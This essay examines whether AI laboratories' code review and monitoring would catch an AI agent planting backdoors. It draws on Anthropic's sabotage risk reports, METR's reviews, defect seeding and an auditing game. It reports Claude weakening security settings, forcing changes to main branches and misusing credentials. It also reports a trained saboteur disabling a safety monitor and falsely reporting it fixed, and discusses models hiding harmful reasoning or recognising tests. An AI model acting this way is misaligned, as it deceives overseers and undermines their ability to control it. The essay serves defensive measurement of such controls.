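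Anthropic says it did not directly train its models to look good to these monitors or to the code reviewers. Such training could teach a model to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

Neither the monitors nor employees found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to one of the pathways, but they did find smaller problems. In the pilot period, Claude sometimes weakened security settings on a user's machine, such as by turning off the signatures that show who made a change. Opus 4.6 very rarely tried to force changes onto a repository's main branch or used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. Forcing a change onto the main branch could bypass the pull request, so a laboratory needs rules that block it whatever the agent's reason.

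### Weak points that Anthropic acknowledges

Claude Code usually asks for permission before running a command the user has not already allowed. Anthropic reports that this check "appears to be weak against even simple attempts" to make a command look relevant to the task. It thinks this is probably because almost none of these requests are malicious, so users stop being careful. This closely resembles the low-prevalence effect in visual search, described earlier. It is an informal observation rather than an experiment, but it comes from the kind of workplace this section covers.

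Most users also let the agent edit code and run simple commands without asking. Anthropic added in the pilot that some did this while using elevated permissions under two-party control. In such cases, a second person may have agreed to the access, but nobody approved each action the agent took with it.

Monitoring coverage is weaker for agents that work without a user present. Only some of these agents run in closed-off environments. Employees occasionally run small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools. The monitors on the most common autonomous agents did not target the sabotage pathways, and Anthropic had not evaluated those monitors for that purpose. A small minority of employees had also opted out of Claude Code monitoring, for reasons such as working with private user data.

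Staff may not find the problem even when an alert is correct. Anthropic did not evaluate its follow-up investigations, and thinks they may miss subtle misbehaviour that leaves no clear proof. Staff are also less likely to investigate rare failures with no obvious path to catastrophe, and a single missing end date could easily look like one.

At Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access to the model weights, and network limits slow large transfers out of sensitive environments. However, the ASL-3 security programme does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. An agent maintaining the weights service under an engineer's login could have much the same access. Anthropic expects not to give Opus 4.6 more permissions than a single insider has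 without further safeguards, but a single insider's permissions may already be enough to cause harm.

Anthropic has no sabotage monitoring for external customers beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems. Another AI laboratory that uses Claude to write its code has to provide these checks itself.

### What METR reviewed

METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and the Opus 4.6 report in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In both reviews, METR agrees that the overall risk is low and that the backdoor pathway contributes little to it. METR also rates Anthropic's reasoning and information on that pathway as sufficient.

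METR read the unredacted reports, asked Anthropic many further questions, and drew on its own measurements of the length of tasks the models can complete. In 2025 it also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. But its lists of evidence include no code review records and no test of whether Anthropic's reviewers would catch a planted flaw. METR's agreement means that it found the argument convincing given what Anthropic told it, but it is not an independent measurement of coverage or detection.

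METR's main objection in 2025 was that Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring, because METR thought Opus 4 could do simple harmful reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic had argued in the pilot that monitors could easily catch harmful intentions in the model's written reasoning, though it acknowledged that its training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

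Anthropic revised the pilot during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers but did not endorse every concern. They said the exercise had supported training changes meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In February 2026, Anthropic's argument about backdoors no longer included the point about catching intentions in written reasoning.

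One of METR's two major objections to the Opus 4.6 report was that the model may recognise when it is being tested. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. Anthropic cites simulated code changes as evidence that the model is unlikely to plant backdoors, but if the model recognised the simulations, its good behaviour in them is poor evidence of how it behaves in the real codebase.

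The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 can do autonomously. Its main evidence was a staff survey in which none of 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably reveal new dangerous abilities.

METR did not think these problems changed the conclusion, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It said it would have been less confident without that record. However, a few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence against backdoors, because a planted flaw can stay dormant for much longer.

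Anthropic settled some of METR's questions privately. For example, it had used an AI model to check whether its training tasks encouraged power-seeking, and told METR that the check had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic human review of those tasks reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in its SHADE-Arena tests of Opus 4.6 that had probably made the model look better at covert tasks than it was. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model's performance on that test, but slightly more likely to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

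### What remains unpublished

The public version of the Opus 4.6 report has five redactions. Anthropic attributes four to intellectual property, though METR describes one of these as commercially sensitive. The fifth, made for public safety, is in the passage on requiring a second employee to approve access to model weights. Outsiders therefore can't fully assess the control that would matter most if a flaw in the weights service got through review.

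METR read all five passages and concluded that publishing them would have drawbacks for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk. It thought some information from one passage could be released with few drawbacks. The general risk report also has an appendix that is entirely redacted for public safety. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, so its judgement does not cover that appendix.

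Redactions at least show readers where information is missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each piece of information it had shared only in private correspondence. The missing details about human review, such as who counts as an approver, are not marked as redactions either, so the public can't tell whether Anthropic is withholding them or has never measured them.

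### When the argument stops applying

Anthropic lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One would be the discovery that a model not much more capable than Opus 4.6 can plant an effective backdoor that stays undetected in Anthropic's production code. This would count even if someone had told the model to do it. Another would be a critical safety or security function where AI does nearly all the important work and no human expert routinely reviews it closely enough to spot serious problems.

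A significant improvement in a new model's reasoning would also be enough. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during AISI's tests in July. The company needs new evidence before it can apply the argument for Opus 4.6 to them. It planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, so the figures above describe its practice in February 2026 and may have changed.

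As models become more capable, Anthropic can rely less on the limits of their abilities and has to rely more on code review and monitoring. Before it does, it should measure how many planted flaws those controls catch end to end.

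## How can an organisation measure whether its controls would catch sabotage?

Clean audits, a low revert rate and a year without incidents don't show that a laboratory's controls would catch sabotage, because undetected sabotage leaves the same record as no sabotage. If an agent planted a flaw in the weights service last spring and nobody has found it, the audits are still clean and the incident list is empty.

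A clean record is stronger evidence that there was no sabotage when the controls have a higher detection rate, but the organisation can't infer that rate from the clean record alone. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent planted one flaw this year, and the controls find nothing. She should lower her estimate to about 1% if the controls catch 90% of planted flaws, but only to about 9% if they catch 10%.

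Anthropic's record of this kind was misleadingly clean in 2026. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, states that by Anthropic's account the earliest incident in its evaluations happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that a disclosure by OpenAI prompted the investigation in July.

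A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon filters. According to a security blogger's commentary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These filters were not part of code review, but a code scanner that failed in the same way would also report no problems.

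### Planting flaws to measure detection

In a seeded test, which software testers call defect seeding, authorised testers submit changes with known flaws and count how many the organisation catches before release. In an example from Ministry of Testing's *Defect seeding*, testers find 15 of 20 seeded defects, which suggests they also find about 75% of real defects, provided the seeded defects behave like real ones.

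Testers also use this method to estimate how many bugs remain. If they found 75% of the seeded bugs and 30 real ones, there were probably about 40 real bugs in total (30/0.75), so about 10 are still hidden. A seeded test can measure how well controls catch sabotage, but it can't estimate how much sabotage there is. A laboratory that has found no real backdoors would get an estimate of zero (0/0.75), however many there are.

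For the weights service, testers could submit a change that leaves the evaluators' access open after day fourteen. They should use the agent's usual account and attach an ordinary request, so that reviewers have no reason to treat the change differently. Two people outside the reviewing team should approve each test and record the exact code beforehand. Otherwise, someone caught planting a real backdoor could claim it was a test.

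The planted flaw must never reach the live service, even if every reviewer misses it. The testers can run the whole exercise on a copy of the service that guards a dummy file. If they use the real pipeline, they need a block, hidden from reviewers and agents, between the last control they are scoring and the live servers. Afterwards, they should remove the flaw, rebuild the package and check that nobody has copied the code elsewhere.

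Reviewers should agree to the programme in advance, which the Linux kernel maintainers did not do, but they should not know when tests will happen. The laboratory should tell them the result of each test and promise not to use individual results to discipline them. It should also submit similar changes without flaws, to measure false alarms.

It is harder to make seeded flaws as rare as real sabotage. If one change in 20 contains a seeded flaw, the laboratory gets results quickly, but its reviewers become more alert than they would be if flaws almost never appeared (the low-prevalence effect). If one in 1,000 does, a team that reviews 1,000 changes a month would need more than three years to collect 40 results. At one in 100, it would need four months. If the laboratory keeps seeding at that rate permanently, the score stays relevant, because reviewers will be used to the same rate of flaws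 when a real one arrives. If the tests stop, reviewers may soon become less alert, and the score would then be too high.

Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's new AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where people approve their comments, and that the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. He doesn't give a detection rate. He reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure what the reviewers miss. A more useful figure is his estimate that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, though it covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

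### What airports have learned

Airports have used a similar test for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that the screener then learns whether they found the image, missed it, or raised an alarm when there was no image. No dangerous object is involved, so the test item is easy to remove. The screener then examines the bag again without the image, in case it also contains a real threat. A code reviewer who finds a seeded flaw should likewise review the rest of the change.

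The best evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. Over four years, 728 screeners at a European airport saw about 1.2 million projected threat images, which appeared in about 3% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

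Screeners with higher scores on projected images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 1.5 times the odds of passing, which is roughly a pass rate of 85% instead of the average 79%. The screeners knew that the airport monitored them with projected images, which suggests that a laboratory could ask for its reviewers' consent and still get useful scores.

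However, screeners found a larger share of projected items than of real ones. Test items tend to be easier to detect than real ones, so a laboratory should also expect its detection rate for seeded sabotage to be too high. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Seeded code could look artificial too, for instance if the testers' coding style differs from the agent's.

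The screeners' average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from recognising the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. A laboratory should replace its planted flaws much faster, because an engineer who has seen the missing end date once will probably look for it next time.

Scoring individuals reliably takes a lot of data. Each screener had to see about 100 projected images for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. Reaching 0.9 took about 480 images on average. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. A code reviewer who sees one seeded flaw a week would need almost two years to see 100, so a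 laboratory should score teams and controls rather than individuals.

Buser and colleagues don't think projected images can replace covert tests. Screeners who encounter threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once they see that the machine hasn't added an image. Reviewers could make a similar mistake by dismissing strange code as another test, so they should treat every flaw as real until the testers confirm otherwise. Projected images also measure only how well screeners read X-rays, while covert tests can cover bag searches and pat-downs too.

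### Scoring each control and the whole process

A laboratory has the same reason to test the whole process as well as each control. Suppose it seeds 40 flaws and gets these invented results:

| What the laboratory scores | Flaws caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, before they see the AI's findings | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| AI reviewer alone | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Whole process, up to release | 24 of 40 | 60% |

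The whole process does worse than the AI reviewer alone because staff dismissed 8 of its 28 correct alerts and found only 4 of the 12 flaws it missed. If the laboratory reported only the AI reviewer's 70% detection rate, it would overlook the dismissed alerts. A flaw should count as caught only if someone identifies it or permanently blocks the change that contains it, because an agent can resubmit a change that was blocked for another reason.

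Outsiders can easily mistake a test of one part of a system for a test of the whole. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview clarifies that the attack testing described in the report covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

### How far can 40 flaws take you?

Catching 24 of 40 seeded flaws gives a detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. Chance alone could therefore explain a sizeable difference between two rounds of testing. Catching 240 of 400 would narrow the interval to about 55% to 65%.

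Even a laboratory that catches all 30 of 30 seeded flaws could have a true miss rate as high as about 10%. At that rate, it would catch all 30 with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. As a rule of thumb, catching *n* out of *n* leaves a possible miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, so a laboratory would have to catch about 300 out of 300 to show that its miss rate is below 1%.

These calculations account only for chance, and they assume that the seeded flaws resemble the ones a saboteur would plant, which is probably false. Testers tend to choose types of flaw that somebody has caught before, so tests tend to leave out types that have always escaped notice. An AI reviewer may also have learned the published examples during training.

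The average can hide a weakness too. Suppose 20 of the 40 flaws were textbook errors, of which the laboratory caught 18, and the other 20 were missing limits like the one in the weights service, of which it caught 6. The total is still 24 of 40, but a saboteur who knew about the difference would only leave out limits, and would be caught 30% of the time. The laboratory should report the detection rate for its worst category alongside the average. It should also get new flaws for each round from people who don't know the existing tests, and report the results for flaws used for the first time separately.

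### One planted flaw or ten

Catching a small share of backdoors may be enough, as Anthropic argues, but only if the saboteur makes many attempts. At a detection rate of 20%, a single planted flaw passes 80% of the time. With ten independent attempts, the laboratory catches at least one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The 89% figure depends heavily on each flaw's chance of being caught being independent of the others. Suppose the 20% is an average across five equally common types of flaw, one that reviewers always catch and four that they never catch. An agent that picks one type at random and uses it ten times has a 20% chance of being caught, the same as if it had planted one flaw. The chances also aren't independent if the agent learns from rejected changes, or if its first successful flaw weakens the checks on the rest.

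Catching one flaw also achieves little unless someone investigates. If an agent makes ten attempts and the detection rate is 20%, an average of eight flaws reach production, and they stay there unless staff respond to the caught ones by searching the agent's other work. If staff recognise sabotage in only a quarter of the flaws they catch, they identify 5% of attempts as sabotage. The chance of exposing the agent over ten attempts then falls from 89% to about 40%.

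### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) planted saboteurs among the models, rather than flaws in the code, to test whether Anthropic's checks on new models would find them.

The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three copies to sabotage the company and used two benign models for comparison. The saboteurs were overt, meaning they were not trained to hide what they did. An automated auditing agent then tested all five models in about 2,100 simulated conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, did not know how each model had been trained and had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

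He identified all five correctly. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic, and each benign model a less than 50% chance. In one conversation, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled the monitor's detection of harmful behaviour and reported that the service was fixed.

Without Bowman, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and scores. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but that evidence got lost when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. He also missed some evidence, including a prompt that led one model to say it planned to insert backdoors.

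Three out of three is a very small sample, compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% by the same calculation as for 30 out of 30. The test was in some ways easier than a real audit, because the saboteurs did not hide and also misbehaved in coding work unrelated to Anthropic. However, the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with models that make only subtle changes resembling honest mistakes, or that behave well when they notice a test.

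The result is evidence about audits of models, not about code review. An auditor has to decide whether a model is a saboteur, and one clear example is enough. If a model openly sabotages 1% of 2,100 conversations, the auditor has about 21 chances to see it. The auditor could also read the models' private reasoning, in which some models stated their aim. A person reviewing the weights change sees one piece of code, perhaps with no statement of intent, and has to catch the particular flaw in it.

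### Records worth keeping

Between tests, a laboratory can keep four records that would reveal a weakening control sooner than an incident would:

- The share of changes to critical code that an independent person read before the merge. Someone other than the coding agents should maintain the list of critical code.
- The time each review took, alongside the size of the change. A long review may still be careless, but approving 400 lines in two minutes is a warning.
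- The seeded detection rate for people, AI reviewers and the whole process, with the number of flaws, the worst category, the false alarm rate and the date of the last test. Regular tests would also expose a control that somebody had switched off.
- The number of alerts that nobody examined, and the share of agent activity that the monitors never saw.

The last record matters because a monitor can't flag what it never receives. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring sends about 50 flagged sessions a week to researchers, but the incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating happened in traffic it sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. A monitor that catches 91% of attacks in the traffic it checks, but checks only 0.2% of all traffic, would catch about one attack in 550.

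A laboratory can also re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts. If a researcher rereads 30 of 1,000 and finds no real problems, up to about 100 of the 1,000 could still be real.
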